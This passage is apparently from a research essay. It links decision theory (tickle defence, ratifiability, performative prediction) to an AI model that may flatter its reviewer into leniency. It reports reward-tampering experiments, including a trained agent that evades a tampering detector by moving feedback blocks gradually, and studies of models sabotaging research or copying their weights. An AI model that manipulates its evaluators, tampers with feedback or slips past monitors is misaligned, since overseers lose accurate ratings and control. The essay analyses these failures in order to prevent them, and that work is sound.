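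Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey defines degrees of belief by choices among gambles, and on his account a deliberating agent has no degree of belief about its present act. But the account is easy to extend. Liu and Price imagine an agent with a digital assistant in its pocket that estimates what the agent will do, and they use those estimates as the missing degrees of belief. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they compare a deliberating agent to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. The board may keep a record of its last display, but nobody should rely on that record until the update finishes.

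James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but accepts something close to it. According to Liu and Price, he thinks a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. An assistant with a long record of flattery could therefore come to expect honesty of itself by deciding to be honest, but it could equally confirm the record by deciding to flatter.

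*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example of a prediction without a decision. Neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain that can control the volunteer's thoughts, and announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer predicts the walk but has not decided to take it. In an artificial agent, a designer can separate prediction from decision by training one component to forecast the agent's acts and another to choose them. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), the agent's model of the environment includes beliefs about its own future actions. So the philosophical arguments do not stop a designer from giving an agent a self-prediction. In a fixed-evaluator agent, the self-prediction is useful because it determines the capture estimate.

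### An agent without a self-prediction

A designer might still side with Levi and build an agent that has no probability for its present act. Such an agent can't have a capture estimate based on that act either. Since $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$,

$$p=\frac{q-0.1}{0.8},$$

so if the assistant thinks the reviewer is captured with probability 0.6, it has in effect given its own flattery a probability of 0.625. Rabinowicz states the general rule that if an agent can't have a probability for an act, it can't have one for any event that depends probabilistically on that act. Without $q$, the assistant cannot calculate $V(M)$ or $V(H)$.

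An agent that accounts for its own influence does not have this difficulty. Levi accepts the versions of expected utility theory that use only the probability of each consequence given each act, and the ordinary CDT assistant needed only those probabilities to choose flattery.

If the agent does not predict its own act, the designer has to supply the baseline, either by hand or from the agent's past conduct. Levi's ban covers only the choice an agent is now making, so it allows the designer to use past conduct. A record of flattery can therefore lead to more flattery, even if the assistant makes no prediction about its present act.

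The designer could also tell the agent to consider every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and choose the act with the better worst case. Honesty is then worth at least 4.2 and flattery at least 1.7, so the assistant is honest. Both acts score higher as $q$ rises, so this rule gives the same result here as a hand-written baseline of perfect honesty.

Removing a self-prediction may be harder than leaving out one number. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can calculate the probability of its act if it knows how likely each consequence is given each act and how likely each act is given each consequence. Suppose the assistant knows how flattery affects reviewers and that nine out of ten captured reviewers received a flattering summary. If it applies both facts to its own case, it can calculate a self-prediction of 0.5.

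### The smoking lesion

Evidential decision theorists have an independent reason to care whether agents know their inclinations. Their theory seems to give bad advice when an act is only a symptom of something the agent wants to avoid. The usual example is the smoking lesion. Smoking is harmless in this story, but a lesion (a gene, in some versions) causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes, so smoking is evidence of future cancer without contributing to it. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining to avoid the bad news. Everitt and colleagues find the story confusing because everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer, so they use a parasite that makes people like cats. Petting a kitten is then evidence of having the parasite.

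The tickle defence is an attempt to show that EDT gives the right advice after all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the population has the gene, and that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does. The craving affects 90% of people with the gene and 10% of the rest. Of those with the craving, 80% smoke, and of those without it, 20% do. Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −100.

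| | Probability of the gene, ignoring the craving | Value | Probability of the gene, given the craving | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.74 | −73 | 0.90 | −89 |
| Abstain | 0.26 | −26 | 0.90 | −90 |

EDT advises someone who doesn't know whether they have the craving to abstain, because lighting a cigarette would be bad news: evidence that they have it. If they already feel the craving, smoking gives them no further evidence of it, so EDT agrees with CDT that they may as well smoke.

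Khan sets out the general argument in symbols. Let $C$ be the common cause, $T$ the inclination (the "tickle") and $A$ the act. If the cause affects the act only through the inclination, then

$$P(A\mid T,C)=P(A\mid T,\lnot C),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(C\mid T,A)=P(C\mid T).$$

The inclination screens off the act from the cause, so once an agent knows its inclination, its choice gives it no further evidence about the cause or any of the cause's other effects.

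### From tickles to metatickles

This version of the defence requires a feeling that reliably signals the hidden cause, which often doesn't exist. For example, a player in Newcomb's problem has no feeling that reveals what is in the opaque box. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Eells assumed a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A *metatickle* is a proposition that describes those beliefs and desires. A player who knows their own metatickle already knows everything their choice could reveal about the common cause, so even by EDT's standards they should take both boxes.

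Huttegger mainly objects that Eells leaves it unclear how the agent comes to know its metatickle. The relevant beliefs and desires might be those the agent had at the outset or those it acquires while deliberating. Jeffrey's version of the defence relies on the beliefs and desires an agent has when deliberation ends. Huttegger uses Skyrms's model to explain how the agent gains this knowledge. As the agent deliberates, it takes in the evidence of its own inclination, so its choice provides less and less new evidence.

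Skyrms showed that, even granting Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, their account of deliberation does not reliably bring EDT and CDT into agreement. Huttegger changes one of the assumptions and finds that the theories agree more widely than people had thought. On his account, they still conflict when an agent expects that it may not do what its deliberation supports.

### An evidential assistant that knows itself

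The defence applies to the assistant only if the reviewer's state depends on something that also shapes the assistant's inclination. Suppose she has spent months marking other assistants from the same training run. If the training produced flatterers, they have probably captured her already. Today's summary can't change her state before she marks it. Let the probability that she is captured be $0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is the inclination to flatter that the training produced.

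The first case is an evidential assistant that knows nothing about its own inclination. It thinks its training was equally likely to produce assistants that always flatter and assistants that never do. If it flatters, it learns that it is a flatterer and that the reviewer is captured with probability 0.9. If it is honest, that probability is 0.1. It therefore values flattery at 7.3 and honesty at 4.2, and it flatters because doing so is evidence that the reviewer is captured.

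Now suppose it knows $p$. The summary tells it nothing more about the training, so the reviewer is captured with the same probability $q=0.1+0.8p$ whichever act it chooses:

$$EEU(M\mid p)=1+7q,\qquad EEU(H\mid p)=4+2q.$$

These are the fixed-evaluator agent's values, and they give the same threshold of 0.625 and the same two stable outcomes. They are also CDT's values in this version of the story, because the summary doesn't actually affect the reviewer. Without self-knowledge, the assistant was certain to flatter, but now whether it flatters depends on its starting belief. If it knows that its inclination is 0.3, it values honesty at 4.68 and flattery at 3.38, so it is honest. At 0.7, it values flattery at 5.62 and honesty at 5.32, so it flatters.

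In the simple version of the defence, the inclination is fixed, so at 0.7 the capture estimate stays at 0.66. In Eells's version, the assistant also learns from its own deliberation. As it leans further towards flattery, $p$ approaches 1 and the capture estimate approaches 0.9. Both versions lead to the same act with the original payoffs, but to different choices with the reversed payoffs. In the reversed case, an assistant with a fixed inclination of 0.7 is honest, while one that keeps updating settles on the mixture at 0.625.

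EDT has a technical difficulty at the endpoints because the standard definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition. An assistant that is certain it will flatter therefore has no defined probability of capture given honesty. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some positive probability. Hájek would instead treat conditional probabilities as basic. Either solution preserves the result, since at $p=0.99$ the assistant still values flattery at about 7.24 and honesty at 5.78.

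### When self-knowledge is incomplete

The equivalence holds only if the inclination accounts for the whole correlation between the act and the reviewer's state. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that many agents don't fully know their own beliefs and desires, and that decision theory should be able to advise them too. Other critics, including Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter and later Arif Ahmed, have argued that a correlation can persist despite self-knowledge.

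This could happen if the common cause affects the step from motive to act. If the smoker's gene also weakened willpower, then among people with equally strong cravings, those who gave in would be more likely to have the gene. Eells ruled this out by assuming the agent believes that the common cause has negligible influence on how the agent gets from its beliefs and desires to a choice. That is a strong assumption for an artificial agent, because the training that produces its inclinations may also shape how it acts on them.

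In the running example, even a modest gap in self-knowledge matters. Let $s$ be the share of the correlation that the known inclination accounts for. The probability of capture is then $sq+0.9(1-s)$ if the assistant flatters and $sq+0.1(1-s)$ if it is honest, and the advantage of flattery is

$$5sq+6.1(1-s)-3.$$

| Share accounted for by the known inclination | Self-prediction above which flattery looks better |
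|---|---|
| 100% | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.11 |
| 55% or less | flattery always looks better |

If the known inclination accounts for 80% of the correlation, an assistant that starts at 0.5 flatters, even though it would have been honest with complete self-knowledge.

The order in which the assistant learns things matters too. Suppose its self-prediction starts at 0.5 and it goes through one round of Skyrms's Darwin map before taking any account of its inclination. Flattery is worth 7.3, honesty 4.2 and the status quo 5.75, so the self-prediction rises to 0.635. That is just above the threshold, so further deliberation leads the assistant to flattery even if it has complete self-knowledge from then on. Khan proves a related result about Huttegger's model: how the tickle operates during deliberation makes no difference to the conclusion in Newcomb's problem,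 but it can change the outcome in Death in Damascus.

### When the act itself moves the evaluator

A more basic objection applies to the original running example, where the summary captures the reviewer. Suppose an evidential assistant knows that its inclination to flatter is only 0.1. If it flatters anyway, the probability that she is captured is still 0.9, because she reacts to the summary itself. The values of the two acts don't depend on the inclination, so the assistant flatters no matter how accurately it knows its inclination.

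Causal graphs show the difference. Spohn explains that if one variable affects another only through a third, knowing the third makes the other two independent. In the smoking lesion, the craving lies between the gene and the cigarette, so knowing about the craving removes the evidence that the cigarette would give about the gene. In the running example, the summary lies between the inclination and the reviewer's state, so nothing the assistant learns about its inclination can remove the evidence that the summary gives about the reviewer's state.

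The tickle defence therefore can't justify a fixed-evaluator design when the agent can influence the evaluator. An agent that faces a real common cause can correctly hold its estimate of the evaluator fixed because it knows its own inclination. The fixed-evaluator agent does the same calculation only because its designer removed the arrow from its actions to the evaluator's state in its causal model. It ignores the effect of its flattery on the evaluator, like a smoker who attributes the link between smoking and cancer to a lesion when smoking actually causes cancer.

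Spohn also considers a third smoking story, in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He thinks a rational person should then avoid having the desire, and should not smoke. In the corresponding reviewer case, the reviewer reads the assistant's working notes before its summary, and she softens if the notes show an eagerness to please. The assistant's inclination now screens off its summary from her state, as the tickle defence requires. But if the assistant can also choose its inclination and accounts for its effect on the reviewer, it would choose to be inclined to flatter, because a settled inclination to flatter is worth 7.3 to it and a settled inclination to be honest is worth 4.2. To remove the incentive to manipulate this reviewer, a designer would have to cut the links to her state from both the assistant's inclination and its summary.

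## Do learning algorithms settle into these equilibria?

The assistants in the previous sections chose by reasoning from a model of the reviewer. Developers more often train an agent by letting it try actions, giving it feedback and adjusting how likely it is to repeat each one. Such an agent need not represent the reviewer's state or predict what it will do itself, but some training methods still make it value its actions exactly as a fixed-evaluator agent does.

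### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method for agents that can tamper with all of their feedback. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of an action in the current situation. The rating is supposed to take long-term consequences into account, so the learner only has to maximise the next rating. In ordinary approval learning, unlike in decoupled approval, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken.

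1. The agent draws an action from its policy (its current probability for each action) and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action, the query, independently from the same policy.
3. The supervisor rates the query. By then, the action from the first step may have corrupted the rating.
4. The algorithm uses this rating to make the query more or less likely in future. It learns nothing directly about the action that the agent carried out.

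In the running example, the assistant would write two summaries each time. The reviewer reads the first, which may capture her, and then marks the second. If the assistant's policy is to flatter with probability $p$, the first summary leaves her captured with probability $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$, whatever the second is like. The average mark is therefore $1+7q$ for a flattering second summary and $4+2q$ for an honest one. These are the fixed-evaluator agent's values when the baseline is the policy itself. The assistant doesn't need to predict its own conduct, because the first summary is a sample of it.

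One version of the method uses a policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected rating. Suppose the assistant's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of flattery. A flattering query changes it by $(1-p)$ times the mark and an honest one by $-p$ times the mark, so the average change is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,[V(M)-V(H)] = p(1-p)(4p-2.5).$$

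Training on average moves the probability of flattery away from 0.625, lowering it if it is below that value and raising it if it is above, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation. Under ordinary approval learning, the reviewer would mark the summary that had just affected her. The last factor would then be 7.3 − 4.2 = 3.1, so training would favour flattery from any starting point.

### When decoupling guarantees honesty

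Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled approval favours the intended behaviour if corruption is *additive and query-independent*. This means that in each state $s$ of the world, tampering adds some fixed amount $c_s$ to the rating, whichever action the supervisor is rating. Write $\delta(k)$ for the true approval of query $k$. The agent draws the query independently of the action that causes the corruption, so the expected corruption is the same for every query, and

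$$V(M)-V(H)=\big(\delta(M)+\mathbb E[c_s]\big)-\big(\delta(H)+\mathbb E[c_s]\big)=\delta(M)-\delta(H).$$

If true approval is the sound reviewer's marks, the difference is 1 − 4 = −3 at every value of $p$, so honesty is the only equilibrium. This is the earlier case of the uniformly lenient reviewer.

This proof requires the supervisor to judge the long-term consequences of actions accurately, including actions that the agent never carries out. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback may be hard to give. The proof doesn't require her to recognise tampering.

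They also think that the assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when there are *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise their own rating more than the ratings of other actions. Flattery is self-aggrandizing in the running example, because capturing the reviewer adds 2 points to an honest summary and 7 to a flattering one. Only the 5-point difference affects the comparison, so the advantage of flattery is $-3+5q$.

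Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method would still usually push training in the right direction if the agent seldom chose self-aggrandizing actions, but they leave a proof to future work. In the running example, this holds for the average update, which favours honesty whenever $p$ is below 0.625. The larger the boost, the rarer these actions must be. Suppose flattery always captures the reviewer, honesty never does, and capture adds $B$ points to flattery alone. Honesty then has the advantage only while $p$ is below $3/B$. This limit is 60% for a boost of 5 points, but 1% for an action that could overwrite its own rating with an extra 300 points. Individual updates are also noisy. If the agent happened to carry out that action and query it in the same round, one huge rating could push $p$ past the limit.

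### How a learner can tamper without an equilibrium

An appendix to the same paper describes a simpler experiment with two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1 and the tampering action has a true approval of 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. This corruption is additive and does not depend on which action is queried, so for any fixed policy, queries about the desired action earn one point more on average.

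The learner in this experiment uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues found that a plain decoupled version of Q-learning valued the tampering action more highly at almost every step. They traced the problem to confounding. The query and the executed action are independent under any given policy, but the policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, both are likely to be tampering. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with corrupted ratings over training as a whole.

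In a hypothetical training run where the policy tampers 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, the expected corruption falls from 9 points to 1.

| Average rating for queries about | First half | Second half | All queries pooled | Both halves weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tampering action | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |
| The desired action | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |

The desired action does better in each half, but tampering does much better in the pooled average because 90% of the queries about tampering came when ratings were inflated. An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of making that query. Rare queries then count for more, which gives the comparison in the last column.

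Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times, drawing the initial value estimates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. They counted the runs in which the learner favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps.

| Algorithm | Runs that mostly favoured the desired action |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
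| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Ordinary approval policy gradient | 0% |

With the correction, the desired action was ahead of tampering on more than half of the steps in every run. The policy-gradient version failed only from very unfavourable starting values, because it then explored too little to learn. Without the correction, the outcome depended on the initial estimates. The learner could learn the desired behaviour if it started with estimates of 0 for the desired action and −1 for tampering, but it tampered when both started at 5.

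Tampering isn't an equilibrium here, since an agent that expected to tamper would rate the desired action at 11 and tampering at 10. The uncorrected learner's estimates reflect this only slowly, because it seldom queries the desired action while it favours tampering. When the estimate for the desired action moves ahead, the learner starts carrying that action out, the corruption stops and the ratings fall to 1. The estimate then drops, and the learner goes back to tampering, whose estimate is still near 10 because it has hardly been updated. A learner can therefore keep returning to manipulation even when honesty is the only stable choice.

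If the learner knew its own policy, this confounding would disappear, much as in the tickle defence, because the query carries no information about the executed action given the policy. The correction compensates for the learner not tracking which policy produced which rating. It does not address self-aggrandizing actions, which distort the comparison even when the policy is fixed.

### Tampering in a three-dimensional world

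Uesato and colleagues also trained neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D environment in which the distance between two blocks encodes each feedback rating. The agent can push or throw these blocks. Its task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

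| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
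| Standard, with feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the benchmark. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. The decoupled policy gradient matched it. The detector failed. It had caught every tampering episode by an agent it hadn't been trained with, but the agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

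Most of the improvement over standard learning came from approval feedback, before any decoupling. An agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to look for the blocks, and the ordinary approval agents tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 26% to 12% in one case and from 18% to 6% in the other. The approval ratings came from a network already trained on secure rewards, so the experiment did not test human supervisors. For most methods, the results are averages of two training runs.

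REALab does not strictly satisfy the assumption of additive, query-independent corruption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But moving a block mainly shifts the number it stores, which is close to what the assumption requires. The experiment did not include an action that, like flattery, makes the evaluator reward that particular action, so it could not show whether a decoupled learner would fall into the manipulative equilibrium.

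### Value-based learners and ratifiability

Decoupled approval makes the expected feedback for an action depend on the learner's whole policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that have this property for other reasons. One example is a self-driving car. On any given day, careful driving may prevent accidents while adding little time to the trip. But once other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it seemed when each day was considered separately.

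Their main theorem concerns learners that estimate the value of each action, and it has two conditions.

- The learner is greedy in the limit, so that the probability of its choosing an action whose estimated value is noticeably below the best falls to zero.
- Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy settles down, the estimates approach the true value of each action under that policy.

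If such a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy is ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. If some other action were better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would switch. Bell and colleagues show that several standard algorithms, including Q-learning, meet the second condition in environments that respond continuously to the policy, provided that the learner keeps a table of values, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

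A ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the player's policy. Taking one box earns 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and taking both adds 5 in either case. A policy of always taking one box therefore earns 10, and a policy of always taking both earns 5. But with the policy held fixed, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that converges can only converge to always taking both, which is the worse policy.

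A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game against an opponent who follows the learner's own policy. Matching on action *a* pays 2, matching on *b* pays 1, and failing to match pays nothing. Always *a*, always *b* and a mixture with one third *a* are all ratifiable. The theorem allows each of them, just as it allows honesty, flattery and the mixture at 0.625 for an assistant trained with decoupled feedback. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't settle on the mixture, so its initial estimates and early experience determine which of the other two it learns. Once the assistant mostly flatters, for example, flattering queries average about 7.3 and the occasional honest one about 5.8, so further exploration reinforces flattery.

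With the reversed payoffs, where each act makes the other look better, deliberation led to flattery 62.5% of the time. The share of flattery instead approaches 100% for a learner that records the average mark for each act, favours the act with the higher average and explores less and less. While the learner favours flattery, flattering summaries get 5.8 and the occasional honest one gets 7.3. Once the honest average passes 5.8, the learner switches to honesty, but honest summaries then get only 1.7, which soon drags their average back down. Honesty can stay ahead only if about 73% of the honest trials were exploratory ones from the periods when the learner favoured flattery, so honest summaries become rare as exploration fades.

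Bell and colleagues prove that if exploration fades and the long-run frequencies of the learner's actions settle, every action with a positive frequency must be equally good when the learner takes only that action. Constant flattery earns 5.8 here and constant honesty earns 1.7, so the learner can't keep dividing its time between them. The uncorrected learner in Uesato and colleagues' experiment returns to tampering for much the same reason.

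Learners that choose at random in proportion to how good each action looks can reach a mixture. Bell and colleagues tested this with an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus whose only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Over tens of thousands of runs, the learners converged reliably to this policy if their temperature, which controls how much they randomise, fell slowly enough, and less reliably if it fell faster.

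Slow cooling does not always make a learner settle. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner close to that mixture drifts away from it. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. In an experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the learner's own mixture, and a loss subtracted ten times as much reward as a win added. The learner kept cycling between the three moves, and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that it never settles.

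### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A related problem arises in supervised learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed what happens when an institution keeps retraining such a model on the latest data. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of error. Retraining repeats the step

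$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each round takes the data as given, although the previous model helped to produce them. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so that

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

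A stable model corresponds to a ratifiable choice by a fixed-evaluator agent, and an optimal model to the choice of an agent that accounts for its own influence.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of a coin toss. The coin's bias depends on the forecast and on a visible feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, repeated retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. For a coin with $X=1$, the stable forecast is 75%, which equals the true probability. The optimal $\theta$ is one third, which gives a forecast of 83% when the true probability is only 77%. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the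 coin more predictable. Optimizing $\theta$ therefore rewards influencing the outcome at the expense of some accuracy, which is the kind of incentive that fixed-evaluator designs are meant to remove.

Their main theorem states when retraining converges. The loss must be strongly convex, so that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and smooth, so that its slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. If

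$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. If any of the three requirements fails, retraining may never converge. In one counterexample, it jumps between 1 and −1 forever. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still gives no guarantee of convergence for repeated retraining outside these conditions.

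The running example falls outside them. The assistant's expected mark is linear in its probability of flattery, so retraining jumps at once to complete honesty if that probability starts below 0.625 and to constant flattery if it starts above. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty when the loss lacks curvature. Suppose the training objective discourages extreme policies by subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(p'-0.5)^2$ from the average mark, where $p'$ is the new probability of flattery. Retraining then has a single stable policy whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 4. With $\gamma=8$, an assistant that starts out always flattering goes to 0.69, 0.53 and 0.45, and eventually to 0.375. Retraining reaches this policy from any starting point, but the assistant then flatters in three summaries out of eight.

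Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. This is reassuring only if the remaining distance is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to a unique stable model that has the highest loss of any model, when each is judged on the data it produces. In the running example, a model that is optimal in this sense would be worse for the designer, because constant flattery earns the highest average mark.

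### Scoring policies and predicting oneself

More recently, researchers have looked for agents that do better than value-based learners when the environment responds to the agent's policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores whole policies by their worst-case expected reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. The agent correctly took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. It also found the best policy in the coordination game and in asymmetric Death in Damascus. But the agent had a full description of each problem from the start, so it did not have to learn about the environment in these tests.

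Scoring whole policies would not help the assistant's designer, because an agent that knows how the reviewer responds to each policy will flatter, as the ordinary CDT assistant does. The method solves Newcomb's problem by giving the agent credit for its influence on the predictor, but the designer wants the agent to ignore its influence on the reviewer.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They describe idealised agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it may cooperate with a copy of itself where betrayal is the standard game-theoretic choice. They prove that if the truth is among the hypotheses these agents consider, the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*,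 in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives a version of the definition in which those beliefs must be accurate about what actually happens but may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Both of the assistant's stable outcomes satisfy it, because in each the assistant predicts its own mark correctly and misjudges only the act it does not take. So accurate self-prediction does not favour honesty here either. Unlike the assistant, an agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe could correct its mistake by trying the other act, so an honest agent that tried flattery would discover that flattery gets a higher mark.

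### Does text about AI misconduct cause misconduct?

Language models learn from large amounts of text about how AI systems behave, and developers worry that a model could come to expect misconduct of itself and then misbehave as a result. The study by Tice and colleagues, introduced earlier, gives stronger evidence for the effect of good expectations than for the effect of bad ones. They measured misalignment with questions that offered one acceptable and one unacceptable action. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI raised the share of unacceptable answers from 45% to 51% on questions the documents covered, but the share stayed at 40% on questions they did not cover. After further training, the model given the extra documents did better than the ordinary model. The harmful effect lasted only in some versions, where the documents came late in training.

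Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment is more worrying. When they removed most discussion of AI from the training data, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 45% to 31% on the first set of questions and from 40% to 22% on the second. Ordinary writing about AI may therefore already make models somewhat worse. However, the models were small, the questions were simple, and training was too expensive to repeat for each condition.

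Other studies disagree about how far such text can shape a model. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid found in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and that documents breaking the association between such exploits and bad character eliminated this wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a similar attempt failed, with misalignment scores staying above the baseline whether the synthetic documents made up half, a tenth or a hundredth of the training mix. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents did not make models coherently misaligned, even when the documents were chosen for their connection with misaligned behaviour, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer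 pairs that a model generated from those documents did. That experiment tested fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out an effect of web text during the much longer initial training.

A small amount of contrary training can outweigh the expectations a model gets from text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) about AI dispatchers who assign ships by a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%. In a related experiment, after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous decisions, a model trained on text about the charter was only 8 percentage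 points more likely to follow it than a model without that training.

If these results carry over to the assistant, text about AI would affect its initial tendency to flatter, but feedback from actual reviewers could soon change it. This matters most near the threshold, where training with decoupled feedback would reinforce a starting tendency of 0.65 but reverse one of 0.60. Baines and colleagues used an invented setting, and they report mixed results elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of documents about a model's intended principles survived reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

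### Do trained models know what they will do?

For a fixed-evaluator agent that predicts itself to settle into one of these equilibria, its predictions of its own behaviour must match what it does. Baines and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they will. The model that had switched to maximising profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter and then made the profitable choice. An assistant like this could sincerely predict that it would be honest, estimate that its reviewer's judgment was sound, and flatter her anyway.

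Other models' descriptions of themselves do change with training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' moral self-assessments shifted when training made them misaligned, and again after realignment training. But a model can be somewhat aware of such a change without being able to say how often it will flatter a particular reviewer, which is the probability the running example depends on.

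Evidence suggests that influence also runs in the other direction, from self-description to conduct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had become misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the misaligned model's descriptions of itself, it too became misaligned, at a slightly higher rate. The increase appeared more in its actions as an agent than in what it said. Self-descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. This comes close to a self-prediction that makes itself true, but the paper gives another possible explanation. Models can pick up traits from a related model's text even when the text doesn't mention those traits, so the content of the self-descriptions may not have been responsible.

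None of these experiments varied an evaluator's state or measured a model's estimate of it, so none tests the mechanism in the running example.

A model can also act on a record of what it has apparently already done. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents taking seriously harmful actions, such as sabotaging research or copying their own weights to another computer. The researchers cut each transcript off partway and asked a model to continue as though the earlier actions were its own. Recent models refused far more often than older ones, and at least among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, refusal depended more on release date than on size. A model that refuses to continue what it has apparently been doing would also be less likely to keep flattering just because it had flattered before. But the harm in these transcripts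 was blatant, and a history of small compliments to a reviewer would be much harder for a model to recognise as misconduct.

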